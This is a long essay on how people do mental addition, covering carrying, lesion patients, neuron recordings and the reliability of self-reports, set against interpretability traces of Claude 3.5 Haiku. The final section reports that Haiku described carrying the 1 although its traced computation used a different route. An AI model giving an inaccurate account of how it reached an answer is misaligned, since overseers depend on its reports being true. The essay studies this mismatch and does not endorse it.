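It is hard to say how often adults use each method. In *Give or Take* (2025), participants said they had remembered the answer to 63% of their additions, used counting for 24% and transformed 10% into easier sums. The same paper cites an earlier figure of 57% for remembering, or "retrieval", on two-digit sums. Hardly anyone can have memorized the answer to 36 + 59, so much of the 57% probably reflects people remembering single-digit sums along the way. If so, "retrieval" could include both people who split the numbers and people who carried.

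### Tens and ones at the same time

The school method takes one column at a time, but people don't seem to read numbers that way. Hans-Christoph Nuerk and two colleagues showed this in 2001 with an easier task, choosing the larger of two numbers. Comparing 47 with 62 only requires seeing that 6 is more than 4, so someone working column by column from the left would never reach the ones.

*Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines* describes how people take longer to compare 47 and 62 than 42 and 57, although both pairs are 15 apart. The larger number also has the larger last digit in 42 and 57, but it has the smaller one in 47 and 62. This difference in timing is called the *unit-decade compatibility effect*. People wouldn't show it if they compared the numbers only as whole quantities, because the distances are equal, or if they compared only the tens digits.

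Conflicting digits have a small but dependable effect on how quickly people compare numbers. *On the limits of language influences on numerical cognition* reports that English and German speakers comparing three-digit numbers were 27 milliseconds slower when the ones digits conflicted with the hundreds digits, and 14 milliseconds slower when the tens digits did. Janssen, Knops and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Whisper Their Names*, found the effect again in 60 French speakers. Although these participants saw only digits, they were also affected by the parts of the spoken number, such as "sixty" and "twelve" in the French word for 72.

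Current theories allow for both whole-number and digit-by-digit processing. In the hybrid model that *Sex Differences in Number Magnitude Processing Strategies* describes, people register the size of the whole number and of each digit in parallel. People can also adjust the balance between the two. *Cognitive control in number processing* (2020) cites an experiment in which the effect grew when more of the pairs had the same tens digit, like 53 and 58, so that the ones digits mattered more often.

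This is closer to how the models work than anything in the single-digit research. The digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found also work simultaneously, as do Claude's two paths. However, comparing two numbers is a different task from adding them, and a person may take in all the digits of 36 and 59 at once but still add them one column at a time.

### The cost of a carry

People take longer and make more errors when a sum requires carrying. This *carry effect* is the best evidence that they do something like the school method in their heads. Larger totals don't fully explain the effect. *Word problems*, a review of what makes arithmetic exercises hard, notes that people take longer on 14 + 9 than on 11 + 12, although both make 23.

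Artemenko and Avcil (2026), in *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic*, measured the effect of carrying and borrowing in 60 children, 62 younger adults and 61 adults over 60. Each person solved up to 128 two-digit additions and subtractions in their head. Half the additions required carrying (58 + 36, for example, but not 51 + 43), and half the subtractions required borrowing. Carrying or borrowing added 1.8 seconds on average, slowing children the most and older adults the least. Younger adults took about 3.7 seconds per problem overall and got 91% right.

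An effect of almost two seconds is far larger than the 20 or 40 milliseconds at issue in the argument about counting. The times are also long enough for these adults to have worked in several steps, so they aren't a close match for a single forward pass. Adults who had to reply at once would be a closer match, but they would probably get more of these sums wrong.

Sums that need a carry vary in difficulty. According to *Categorical and continuous*, 24 + 37 is easier than 17 + 39, although both need a carry and the totals are similar. The ones add up to 11 in the first sum and 16 in the second. Artemenko and Avcil confirmed that both the carry and the size of the ones' sum affect how long people take to add, in all three age groups. The school method would produce this pattern, because a person has to add 7 and 9 before carrying, and the problem-size effect makes that slower than adding 4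 and 7.

Splitting both numbers would also produce the carry effect, and keeping one number whole would more or less produce it, so the effect can't identify the school method by itself. It does count against rounding and correcting. If most people did that, sums like 17 + 39 should be easy, because 39 is almost 40. But people find sums hardest when the ones digits add up to 16 or more, which requires both digits to be at least 7, and those sums are the best suited to rounding. Some people may still round some of the time, but rounding can't be what usually happens in these experiments.

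Claude's own method has no carrying step. It finds the last digit of 6 + 9 in the same way as the last digit of 6 + 2. A person who added like this would have no obvious reason to slow down by a second or more whenever the ones digits add up to ten or more. This difference between people and the trace of Claude is based on measurements of both.

Eye movements suggest that people start with the ones, as in the school method. Goettfried and Zamarian describe a study in which people checked sums such as 18 + 27 and 13 + 32. When a sum required a carry, they looked longer at the ones, especially those of the second number. The researchers concluded that people first add the ones exactly, instead of estimating, to find out whether they will have to carry. This order may depend partly on language, though. Artemenko and Avcil's participants spoke German, which names the ones before the tens ("nine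 and fifty" for 59), and *Word problems* notes that the structure of a language can influence the carry effect.

### In the market and on paper

All these experiments used printed sums like the ones in school exercises. In 1985 Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann published a study of five children aged 9 to 15 who sold goods in the streets and markets of Recife, Brazil. The researchers posed as customers and asked what purchases would cost. The children answered 98% of these questions correctly. Later the researchers tested them on the same kinds of calculation, with pencil and paper available. The children got 74% right when the problem came as a short story and 37% when it came as bare numbers.

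One 12-year-old sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. When asked the price of four, he started from the 105 he knew three cost, then added 30 to get 135 and 5 more to get 140. In the test, he worked out 35 × 4 by the school method. He multiplied 4 by 5 to get 20, wrote the 0 and carried the 2. Then he added the 2 to the 3 before multiplying by 4, instead of after, and wrote 200.

Five children are too few to support the percentages, and a seller has good reason to get prices right. But in 2025 Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported similar results from a much larger study of 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all could do complicated sums at work, but they failed at calculations that were no harder when these were presented in the abstract form used in schools. Children from nearby schools who had never sold anything showed the opposite pattern,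 which suggests that a person can be good at either kind of arithmetic without being good at the other.

The boy's answer of 200 is also evidence that he was following the school method with one step out of place. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton systematically studied such mistakes in 1978, mostly in written subtraction. They found that pupils who seem careless often follow a faulty procedure consistently. In one common fault, the pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. For 62 − 38 this gives 8 − 2 = 6 and 6 − 3 = 3, so the pupil writes 36 instead of 24. Brown and Burton wrote a computer program that contained many such faults, which they called bugs, and could often reproduce a pupil's whole set of wrong answers.

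Errors like these are much more specific evidence of a person's method than slow responses are. Someone who rounded 62 − 38 to 60 − 40 would expect about 20 and would be unlikely to accept 36. A pupil who writes 36 without hesitation must be working column by column without considering the size of the numbers. So the first premise of the argument about non-human computation is true for children working with a pencil.

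### When people work from the right

Adults who know how to add in either direction can choose the one that suits the sum. Goettfried and Zamarian describe an experiment in which younger and older adults learned to add three-digit numbers both from the ones up, as at school, and from the hundreds down. They were generally slower when they started with the ones, but when given a choice, they started there more often as the number of carries increased. Younger adults did this more than older adults.

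The sum 519 + 461 suggests why. Starting from the left, 500 and 400 make 900, and 10 and 60 bring the total to 970. Then 9 and 1 make another ten, so the 7 has to become an 8. Every carry forces a person working from the left to revise a digit, which a person working from the right never has to do. When nothing carries, working from the left requires no revision, and it produces the digits in the order English speakers say them.

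If carries lead people to switch to a slower method, part of the extra time in the carry effect comes from that switch rather than from the carrying. The experiment also offered only two methods, so it can't show how many of these people would have rounded if they could use any method.

People are most likely to use the school method on paper, on long numbers, and on sums with several carries, particularly if the sum looks like an exercise. They are least likely to use it for single digits (where it doesn't apply), for prices and other familiar quantities, and for judging whether an answer can be right. The sum 36 + 59 falls between these cases because it has two-digit numbers and one carry, and 59 is easy to round to 60. Some adults probably carry the one, and others split the numbers into tens and ones or add 60 and subtract 1. The premise that people add by the school method describes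 only the first group, and the experiments so far don't show how large that group is.

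## Brain injury and brain recordings of calculation

We can't tell from response times whether an adult who answers 95 also formed a rough idea of the total along the way. Brain injuries can help answer this because they sometimes destroy one part of a skill and leave another working. Ameisen and colleagues did something similar on purpose by reversing groups of features in Haiku, which made the last digit of its answer wrong but left the rough size right.

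In 1991 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen described a man with a large injury to the left half of his brain. Discover's *A Head for Numbers* calls him Monsieur N. and reports that Dehaene nicknamed him "the approximate man". He could still tell which of two numbers was bigger, but he had trouble reading numbers aloud and couldn't add or multiply them. He couldn't say whether 2 + 2 was 3, 4 or 5, but he knew it was less than 9. That he could reject 9 after losing the arithmetic facts suggests that people calculate with more than memorised facts and written procedures.

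### Three codes for a number

By 1992 Dehaene had a theory to explain such cases, and in 1995 he and Cohen linked it to particular parts of the brain. This *triple-code model* is still the most influential theory of how the brain handles numbers. *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain* (Dehaene, 2002) describes the three codes as follows.

| Code | Form of the number 12 | Proposed place | Main uses |
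|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | The digits 1 and 2, in order | Underside of the brain towards the back, on both sides | Calculating with several digits, telling odd from even |
| Verbal | The word "twelve" | Language areas, on the left only | Recalling facts such as "nine times nine, eighty-one" |
| Quantity | A place on a mental number line, near 11 and 13 | Lower part of the parietal lobes, on both sides | Comparing and estimating |

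On the left side of the brain, each code connects directly to the other two, so a person can read 47 aloud without thinking about how large it is. The right side has only the visual and quantity codes, and nerve fibres link these to their counterparts on the left. Areas at the front of the brain keep track of the goal and select the route.

To answer 3 × 3, a person turns the digits into the words "three times three" and recalls the next word, "nine", from memory, like the end of a line in a nursery rhyme. This direct route works only for sums and products that the person has practised a lot. For other simple problems, including most subtractions, the person turns the digits into quantities, works with those, and finds the word for the result.

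People can decide whether 9 is larger than 5 by comparing their places on the number line, without using words. They are slower when the places are close together, as with 9 and 8. Dehaene argued from similar timings that people convert even two-digit numbers into whole quantities before comparing them. Nuerk later found that people are slower when the larger number has the smaller ones digit, which shows that Dehaene's explanation is incomplete.

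Dehaene assigns multi-digit calculation to the visual code but doesn't work through an example. Under his model, a person adding 36 + 59 would presumably picture the digits in their places, recall "six plus nine, fifteen" in words, and then place the 5 and the carried 1 in the picture. Meanwhile, the person could use the quantity code to estimate a total near 100 and so catch a mistake such as 815, which comes from writing the column totals, 8 and 15, side by side.

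The triple-code model is therefore compatible with people using the school method in their heads. The model adds a sense of size that the school method lacks, but in this example the estimate only checks the answer, whereas in Haiku it determines the tens digit.

### Losing the words or the quantities

The model predicts that if surgery or a stroke cuts the connection between the two halves of the brain, the right half will still be able to compare numbers but not add them, because it has no verbal code. When experimenters flashed 5 and 6 where only the right half could see them, patients could, as predicted, indicate that 5 was smaller than 6, but they couldn't read the digits aloud or work out 5 + 6.

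Two other patients, with injuries towards the back of the left side, couldn't read words at all and misread most numbers of more than one digit. They made mistakes in written arithmetic because they misread the problem. For 2 × 3, a patient might say "two times five" and answer ten. They made no mistakes when someone read the same problems to them. When Dehaene and Cohen showed them 44 pairs of two-digit numbers, both patients pointed to the larger number every time, though they misread about 90% of the pairs when reading aloud. A patient might also read 3 − 1 as "nine minus one" and then correctly answer "two". In the model, the undamaged right side recognises the 3 and the 1, and the patient can subtract using their quantities without the words.

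Monsieur N.'s case alone doesn't prove that exact and rough calculation are separate. Rejecting 9 is easier than choosing between 3 and 4, so a general loss of ability might leave only the easier task intact. Neurologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which one patient keeps the first ability and loses the second, while another shows the reverse.

Dehaene and Cohen reported such a pair in 1997. One patient had an injury deep in the left side of the brain and had lost multiplication facts such as 3 × 3, along with the alphabet, nursery rhymes and prayers, but could still compare numbers and do simple additions and subtractions. The other had damage in the parietal region that holds the quantity code in the model. He could read and write numbers and still knew 2 + 2 and 3 × 3, but he got 75% of simple subtractions wrong, with answers such as 6 − 3 = 7. Asked what number falls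 halfway between 4 and 8, he said 3, though he had little trouble finding the middle of two letters, days or months. He kept some sense of quantity, since he chose the wrong number in only 16% of comparisons, when guessing would have given 50%.

In both this pair of patients and the experiments on Haiku, each kind of damage spares what the other destroys. But the patient with parietal damage had kept whole facts, such as "three times three, nine", whereas Haiku's exact path finds only the last digit of a longer sum. Dehaene doesn't report whether any of these patients could get the last digit of a two-digit sum right while getting the sum's size wrong.

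*The Calculating Brain* (Nieder, 2025), a review of research on numbers in the brain, describes patients who lost multiplication but kept subtraction, and others with the reverse. The model explains both patterns, because people recite multiplication tables but mostly work subtractions out. In the model, addition falls in between because people remember some sums and work out others, so damage that affects both routes should affect addition too. Nieder concludes that the losses often follow this division between remembering and working out, but not always. The model fits less well with his report that damage to the *intraparietal sulcus*, a groove in the parietal lobe that is central to the quantity code, impairs exact calculation with several digits as well as estimation. Exact calculation and estimation may be easier to separate for 2 + 2 than for 36 + 59.

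### A separate place for procedures

A patient with dementia in Nieder's review provides evidence that something like the school method is a separate skill. The patient still knew addition, subtraction and multiplication facts but had severe difficulty with multi-digit sums, decimals and fractions. These are the facts a pupil uses within each column, so the patient had lost only the procedure for combining them. Nieder doesn't say whether the patient was working on paper, so the case can't show that people normally follow that procedure in their heads.

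Knowing why arithmetic works also seems to be partly separate from doing it. One patient couldn't recall 4 × 9 but could find it by adding 9 × 2 to 9 × 2. Another, after surgery on a left parietal tumour, couldn't use the fact that 13 + 9 is 22 to answer 9 + 13, but could still do some simple calculations. A language model may similarly derive a fact it can't recall when it writes out its working, but the trace of Haiku shows no such switch of method within a forward pass.

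Brain scans of healthy people also indicate that longer calculations require more than recall. Nieder describes an analysis of many scanning studies that compared problems like 2 + 3, which adults usually remember, with problems like 43 − 27. The harder problems produced more activity at the front of the brain and in the parietal lobes on both sides. Researchers associate the frontal areas with attention and with holding information in mind. When the ones add up to 15, for example, a person has to remember the 5 and the carried 1 while adding the tens. The scans don't show whether people were carrying, rounding or splitting the numbers.

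### Exact and rough sums in two languages

In 1999 Dehaene, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and three colleagues tested people without brain injuries to see whether exact and rough addition rely on different codes. They trained eight people who spoke Russian and English on 12 sums of two-digit numbers, written out in words. For exact addition, the participants chose the correct answer from two close numbers, and for rough addition, they chose the number nearer to the answer. Down To Earth's *A head for figures* gives the example of 53 + 68, where the exact task is to decide whether the sum is 121 or 127 and the rough task is to decide whether it is closer to 120 or 150.

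Training made people faster at both tasks. The researchers then gave them the same sums in their other language, along with new sums of similar size. In the exact task, people were slower in the untrained language and on new sums. The Los Angeles Times' *Numbers and Our Divided Brain* reports a delay of a full second in the untrained language. In the rough task, neither change affected their speed. The researchers concluded that people had stored each exact answer separately, perhaps as a string of words, and had learned the rough answers in a form that didn't depend on language.

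Translation alone wouldn't explain this, because people had to read number words in both tasks. But the groups were tiny, apparently only four people per task. A second group of bilinguals showed the same pattern with harder material. A change of language slowed their exact addition, including addition in base 6 and base 8, but not their estimates of cube roots and logarithms.

Training also limits what the result shows about ordinary mental arithmetic. After enough practice, people may recall "fifty-three plus sixty-eight, one hundred and twenty-one" as they recall a multiplication fact. Someone who sees 36 + 59 for the first time has no memorized phrase to recall. Choosing between close answers also doesn't always require the full sum. In the newspaper's example, 3 + 8 makes 11, so the answer ends in 1, and a person could choose 121 without adding the tens. Haiku's exact path uses this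 shortcut, but the experiment wasn't designed to detect it in people.

The team next compared the two tasks in a brain scanner, using the same sums for both and changing only the possible answers. Rough addition produced more activity in the parietal lobes on both sides, while exact addition produced more in a left frontal area that is also active when people think of a verb to go with a noun. These are differences in degree. Dehaene also notes that the parietal lobes are active when people multiply single digits, which they could do from memory.

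The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp, because scanners are too slow to show whether exact and rough addition differed during the calculation or only when people chose between the answers. The signals for the two tasks diverged about 220 milliseconds after the sum appeared, before people had seen the possible answers, so the difference can't come entirely from choosing. But the tasks came in separate blocks, so people knew in advance which kind of answer they would need and could have prepared differently.

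### Estimating without school

A 2004 study by the linguist Pierre Pica and his colleagues makes it unlikely that rough addition is a by-product of years of exact sums at school. They worked with the Mundurucu, an Indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon whose number words run only to about five. Nieder translates the higher ones as "three-ish", "four-ish" and "five-ish", because speakers use them as estimates.

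The researchers showed Mundurucu and French adults animations in which sets of dots came together or separated. With large sets, the Mundurucu estimated the results as precisely as the French. With small sets, the French could calculate exactly and made few errors, especially in subtraction, while the Mundurucu still estimated and did worse.

The Mundurucu had never learned the school method, yet their estimates were as good as those of people who had. This counts against the idea that mental shortcuts are what remains of the school method when memory runs short. Rough calculation must have another origin, at least when the quantities are shown as dots. Nieder also cites evidence that children of five or six use the same rough sense of number to estimate sums they hear in words, before they have formal lessons in arithmetic.

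Infants and monkeys can estimate too. When nine-month-old babies watched eight objects and then eight more go into a box, they looked longer if the box held only eight than if it held sixteen, but they didn't react differently to twelve and sixteen. Trained monkeys added two sets of dots about as well as college students who were estimating. The ability to estimate seems to be old and widespread in animals, though a calculator works without it.

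### Electrodes in the calculating brain

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes on or in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to locate the source of their seizures. These electrodes also let researchers record brain activity more precisely than a scanner does. Nieder describes recordings in which small areas around the intraparietal sulcus became more active when patients added numerals than when they did a task without arithmetic. Some of these areas also responded when the patients read, heard or said words about number.

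Other recordings cast doubt on a later version of the triple-code model, which located the recall of arithmetic facts in the left *angular gyrus*, just behind the intraparietal sulcus. Many scanning studies had found activity there during simple arithmetic. But electrodes showed that the region mostly became less active, and the few active sites lay close to neighbouring areas. The scans may have blurred the boundary between the angular gyrus and those areas.

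Researchers can also interrupt calculation by applying a weak current to part of the brain. This is the nearest human equivalent to silencing part of a language model, though the current affects a whole patch of tissue. In one study, disrupting the right parietal lobe impaired subtraction but not multiplication. In another, disrupting the area around the intraparietal sulcus in either hemisphere impaired both multiplication and addition. A third study linked the left hemisphere to recalling facts and the right to approximation, which is consistent with the triple-code model.

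Another study used magnetic pulses from outside the head to disrupt 52 places in the brain, one at a time. Addition errors were most common (35%) when the pulses hit a site in the left temporal lobe, and subtraction errors were most common (40%) at a site in the right angular gyrus. No site reliably disrupted only one operation. Participants answered aloud, so some errors may have come from trouble with speaking.

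### Cells for numbers and for the plus sign

The most detailed recordings come from single neurons. In *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018) recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory, while patients did simple calculations with dots and with numerals. Some neurons responded most to a particular number of dots, such as three, and less to nearby numbers. A separate group, about 3% of the neurons, responded to particular numerals. These were much more selective, but a neuron that responded most to the numeral 3 still responded a little to 2 and 4. The University of Tübingen's *Nerve cells in the human brain can count* interprets this as a sign that the neurons have learned the digits' values.

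The 2018 experiment used at most five dots and later recordings used at most nine, too few to reveal a circular code with a period of ten. In the later recordings, neurons represented zero to four dots differently from five to nine. This change occurs near the number at which Uittenhove and colleagues think adults stop counting automatically, though recognising a few dots at a glance is a different task from adding 3 and 1.

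Kutter, Boström and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain*, found some neurons that were more active when patients had to add and others that were more active when they had to subtract. The instruction could be a sign or a word, so the neurons weren't just responding to the shape of a plus sign. The activity of about 6% of the neurons in the region varied with the operation, and a computer program could predict from their combined activity which operation the patient was about to use.

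In the hippocampus, one part of the region, the same neurons remained active while the patient kept the instruction in mind. In the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex, different neurons took over from moment to moment. Nieder suggests that the shifting activity stores the instruction briefly and that the steady activity in the hippocampus helps carry it out. This is a hypothesis based on when the neurons were active, since nobody silenced them to see whether the answers changed.

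Later research has added cases without tracing a full calculation. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024) found human neurons that respond to zero, either as an empty display or as the numeral 0. *Recruitment of the premotor cortex during arithmetic operations by the monkey* describes neurons in an area that prepares movements. The monkeys added with the right hand and subtracted with the left, and many neurons first signalled the operation and then the movement that would carry it out. These recordings follow arithmetic from one stage to another, but the second stage is a hand movement rather than a number.

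### One code, three codes or many

The psychologist Michael McCloskey proposed a simpler theory than Dehaene's. In McCloskey's account, the brain converts every number into one abstract code, whether someone reads "seven", sees 7 or hears the word. All calculation uses this code, and separate systems turn the answer back into digits or words.

The patients who misread numbers but compared them perfectly are hard to explain with this theory. If they had failed to convert the digits into the abstract code, they should have made mistakes in comparisons too. If they had converted the digits correctly and only failed to find the words, they should have solved written problems correctly, even if they then misnamed the answer. Instead, they answered the problem as they had misread it. The bilingual experiment is also hard to explain, because exact answers in an abstract code shouldn't depend so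 heavily on the language of training.

Jamie Campbell, who with Chen defended the view that people recall simple sums from memory, joined James Clark in arguing for more variety in how people represent numbers. In their theory, people have several codes tied to digits, words and other forms, and these codes constantly influence one another. How someone calculates can therefore depend on how the problem is written and on that person's habits. The effect of spoken number names on Janssen and colleagues' French participants fits this theory well. The theory is harder to test, though, because almost any pattern of mistakes might result from some mixture of codes.

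Newer evidence also counts against parts of the triple-code model. Dehaene described the quantity code as independent of notation, so that five dots and the numeral 5 activate the same representation. Scans show that dots and numerals activate overlapping areas, but Nieder reports that the detailed patterns within those areas have little in common, which is consistent with the separate groups of neurons in the temporal lobe. He also concludes that the brain handles mathematics and language largely independently. One of the studies he cites found that people recalled multiplication facts without using the main language areas, which is hard to reconcile with the model's claim that such facts are stored as words.

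In 2017 Tali Leibovich and her colleagues questioned whether people have a dedicated sense of number. A larger set of dots usually covers more area or is more crowded, so people who seem to judge number may be judging area or crowding instead. Nieder replies that careful controls show infants do notice number itself, but he accepts that researchers still disagree about whether the ability is inborn or develops through experience. Piazza and Eger (2015), in *Neural foundations and functional specificity of number representations*, add that the parietal lobes respond much less selectively to number than visual areas do to other categories.

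This criticism weakens the evidence from babies, monkeys and the Mundurucu more than the evidence from Monsieur N. He was judging a sum made of number symbols, and the symbol 9 is no larger than the symbol 4. He could apply his sense of size to arithmetic, whatever it was originally for.

### From regions to steps

Brain evidence is much coarser than the evidence from language models. Nobody has traced the steps a person's brain takes to add 36 and 59, as researchers did with Haiku, or silenced a few chosen neurons to see how the person's answer changed, as they did with Llama. Researchers record from a small sample of neurons in places that surgeons chose for medical reasons, often outside the parietal areas that matter most to the theories.

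Nieder describes a scanning study that comes closer to separating the steps, in which people multiplied or divided numbers of dots. Activity in visual and several other areas reflected the numbers they had seen, while activity in the angular gyrus and part of the frontal lobe reflected their answer. Nieder writes that how neurons get from the numbers to the answer is "yet to be explored". Magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from moment to moment, can distinguish addition from subtraction as people calculate, but it does not identify the steps.

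Even when decoding brain recordings works, the results are modest compared with those in language models. Another team trained a program to recognise rightward eye movements from activity in the parietal lobes, then applied it to people doing sums. It classified 61% of additions as rightward movements, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. This is the direction expected if people move right along a mental number line when they add. The result suggests that addition and eye movements share some brain activity, but it doesn't explain how people work out a sum such as 36 + 59.

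The patients are better evidence against the idea that people calculate only by the school method, since Monsieur N. kept a sense of size that the method doesn't use. His case doesn't show that healthy people combine size with a last digit as Haiku does. Researchers could test that by asking patients with similar injuries to judge wrong answers to 36 + 59. A patient who accepted 94 but rejected 25 would be relying on size, while one who did the reverse would be relying on the last digit, or at least on whether the answer is odd or even. Dehaene's model allows for the second kind of patient because it places the odd-even judgement in the visual code, which damage to the sense of quantity may not affect.

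## What people and models say about how they calculated

Claude's arithmetic looks stranger because Claude describes it wrongly. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to give 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the trace of Claude's computation shows that it used a different one.

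The original trace used the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=", so Haiku might have carried the 1 in the conversation and used its two paths only for bare sums. The researchers checked by tracing the 95 in the conversation, and found the same features for the numbers, the lookups and the sum. Haiku's explanation was therefore wrong about the calculation it had just done. This check traced only the answer, so it doesn't show how Haiku produced the explanation.

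Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to calculate and to explain by different processes. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers whenever it predicts text badly, and these adjustments eventually produced circuits that add. Haiku's explanations imitate the ones people write. Nothing in training forces the explanations to match the circuits. The idea is plausible, but one conversation can't confirm it. A stronger test would be to train a model on text in which people explain addition differently, and see whether its explanations change while its circuits stay the same.

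The question "how did you get that?" is also ambiguous. A teacher who asks it often wants the pupil to show that the answer is right. Haiku's reply does that, and is wrong only as a description of how Haiku reached the answer. This mismatch would be a sign of non-human calculation only if people can accurately describe how they calculate.

### Reasons that sound right

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their own choices and judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

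In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". This made them more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected word doubled from 10% to 20%. When asked why, students said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. They hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could still recall them.

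Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with theories about what would plausibly cause it. When such an explanation is right, it is because the theory is right, not because the person observed the process. Lindsey and colleagues suggest something similar about Haiku. Someone who had never seen the trace could give the same account of how to get 95, so Haiku's account is not evidence that it can detect its own calculation.

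These studies don't settle how well people report arithmetic. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. People were also reporting what influenced a choice, such as picking the right-hand stockings, which involves no intermediate results to remember. Multiplying 17 by 45 mentally involves several.

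### When people can report their steps

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the inaccurate reports came from asking people about things they had never attended to. In their theory, people can report what passes through short-term memory, which holds about four familiar items at a time. A person who adds 3 and 4 attends to the two numbers, the plus sign and the answer. The 7 comes directly from long-term memory, so there are no intermediate steps to report.

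To multiply 17 by 45, a person first multiplies 45 by 7, carrying a 3, and gets 315. Then they multiply 45 by the 1 in the tens place and add the two products to get 765. Each of these numbers passes through short-term memory, so the person could mention it while working or soon afterwards. Ericsson and Simon expected such reports to capture steps that last a second or two, but not shorter ones.

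Practice also hides steps from the person doing them. A highly practised process typically runs about ten times as fast, and its intermediate results no longer enter short-term memory. If adults add the smallest numbers by counting very fast, as Barrouillet and Thevenot believe, the missing intermediate results would explain why they say they simply remembered the answer.

The answer also depends on how the question is asked. If an experimenter asks "How did you do these tasks?" after a long series of problems, a person may generalise from the few they remember, or do one again and describe that. They may also rely on what they know about how such problems ought to be done, which for arithmetic is often the school method.

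By these standards, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku a fairly good question, because it was about a single sum, came right after Haiku had done it, and didn't suggest a method. Haiku's reply was also specific, which would normally count in its favour. Ericsson and Simon point out that it is hard to explain how someone could name a particular relevant step unless they remembered taking it. But they add that the step should agree with other evidence, and the carrying Haiku described doesn't. Specific steps are also easier to reconstruct for a sum than for most puzzles, because anyone who knows the school method can work out "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" from the numbers alone.

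### Testing what people report

In 2001 Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft tested whether instructions affect how adults say they do simple arithmetic. Some participants heard instructions that favoured remembering the answer, while others heard instructions that favoured working it out. Each group reported using the favoured strategy more often. Studies like LeFevre's relied on adults to say when they had remembered an answer, so different instructions might have produced different figures.

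Such a shift may occur because people describe the same calculation differently or because the instructions change how they calculate. *First- and second-order reactivity to verbal protocols* describes a related problem among 99 fourteen-year-olds who answered six questions on two occasions a week apart. In one group, 58 students wrote down their answers and explanations, while the other 41 said their thoughts aloud during and after each problem. The two groups used a different mix of strategies in the first session. The way an experimenter collects reports can therefore affect the result, even if the experimenter suggests no strategy.

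Other evidence supports people's reports. Adults are usually faster and more accurate on the sums they say they remembered than on those they say they worked out. *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use* provides similar evidence for children. In that study, 106 Dutch pupils solved simple multiplications and then explained how, and their explanations largely fitted the known patterns of solution times, errors and strategy choice. We wouldn't expect these results if people invented their explanations without regard to what they had done.

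Agreement between people's reports and their response times is limited evidence that the reports are accurate, because people may base the reports on the times. Someone who answers quickly may infer, "That was fast, so I must have remembered it." Agreement with errors or with comparisons between particular sums is harder to explain this way.

Researchers have also tried to identify people's methods without asking them. In 2007 Thevenot and two colleagues asked people to add two numbers and then decide whether another number had been one of the two. Someone who works out 28 + 13 as 28 + 10 + 3 produces other numbers along the way, so they should find it harder to recognise the original ones. People took 1,180 milliseconds to decide after small sums and 1,562 after large ones. When people had only compared the two numbers' sizes, the times hardly differed between small and large numbers.

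Metcalfe (2010), in *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults*, suspected that part of this delay came from switching tasks after a hard sum. He tested 24 students, and on some trials he replaced the recognition question with one about whether a number was odd or even, which requires no memory of the sum. Recognition was 390 milliseconds slower after large additions than after large comparisons, but the odd-even judgement was also 162 milliseconds slower, so switching could account for about 40% of the delay. In later experiments the method also failed to detect at least one factor known to affect how people calculate. Metcalfe concluded that the method wasn't worth trying to repair, so psychologists still rely partly on what people tell them.

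### Children who said they had calculated

The closest human parallel to Haiku's mistake comes from Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern's 1998 study of German second-graders. The children solved problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. They could add 5 and then subtract it, or notice that the fives cancel and say 18. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes how the researchers compared what the children said with how long they took.

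Of 39 children, the 31 who didn't use the shortcut in the first session continued for seven more weekly sessions. After each problem, the children explained how they had solved it. The researchers counted an answer as an unconscious shortcut if it took no more than 4 seconds and the child showed no sign of calculating, but said afterwards that they had calculated. They counted an equally fast answer as a conscious shortcut if the child said they hadn't added or subtracted.

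Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they used it consciously. In four of the sessions, some of them received only problems that could be solved with the shortcut. On the three problems just before these children first reported the shortcut, they used it unconsciously 80% of the time, compared with 9% over the whole experiment.

The times are fast partly because the researchers only counted answers given within 4 seconds. But the children averaged 12 seconds on the three problems before their first unconscious shortcut, then took less than 3 seconds when they used it. If they had just been getting faster at adding and subtracting, their times should have fallen more gradually.

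So these children, like Haiku, described a full calculation that they probably hadn't done. Some may have noticed the shortcut but not mentioned it because they thought the experimenter wanted them to calculate. Siegler instead attributes the delay to the strategy's strength in memory. He and Roberto Araya built a computer simulation in which a child can describe a strategy once the total time spent using it passes a threshold. One use of a 12-second strategy therefore counts as much as four uses of a 3-second strategy. They designed the simulation to reproduce the children's results, so it offers an explanation but doesn't independently confirm it.

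Ericsson and Simon claim that practice makes steps harder to report. The children's reports need not contradict this, because the children learned to report which strategy they had used, not the steps by which they noticed that two numbers were equal. Similarly, a practised adult can say "I remembered it" without knowing how they retrieved the answer.

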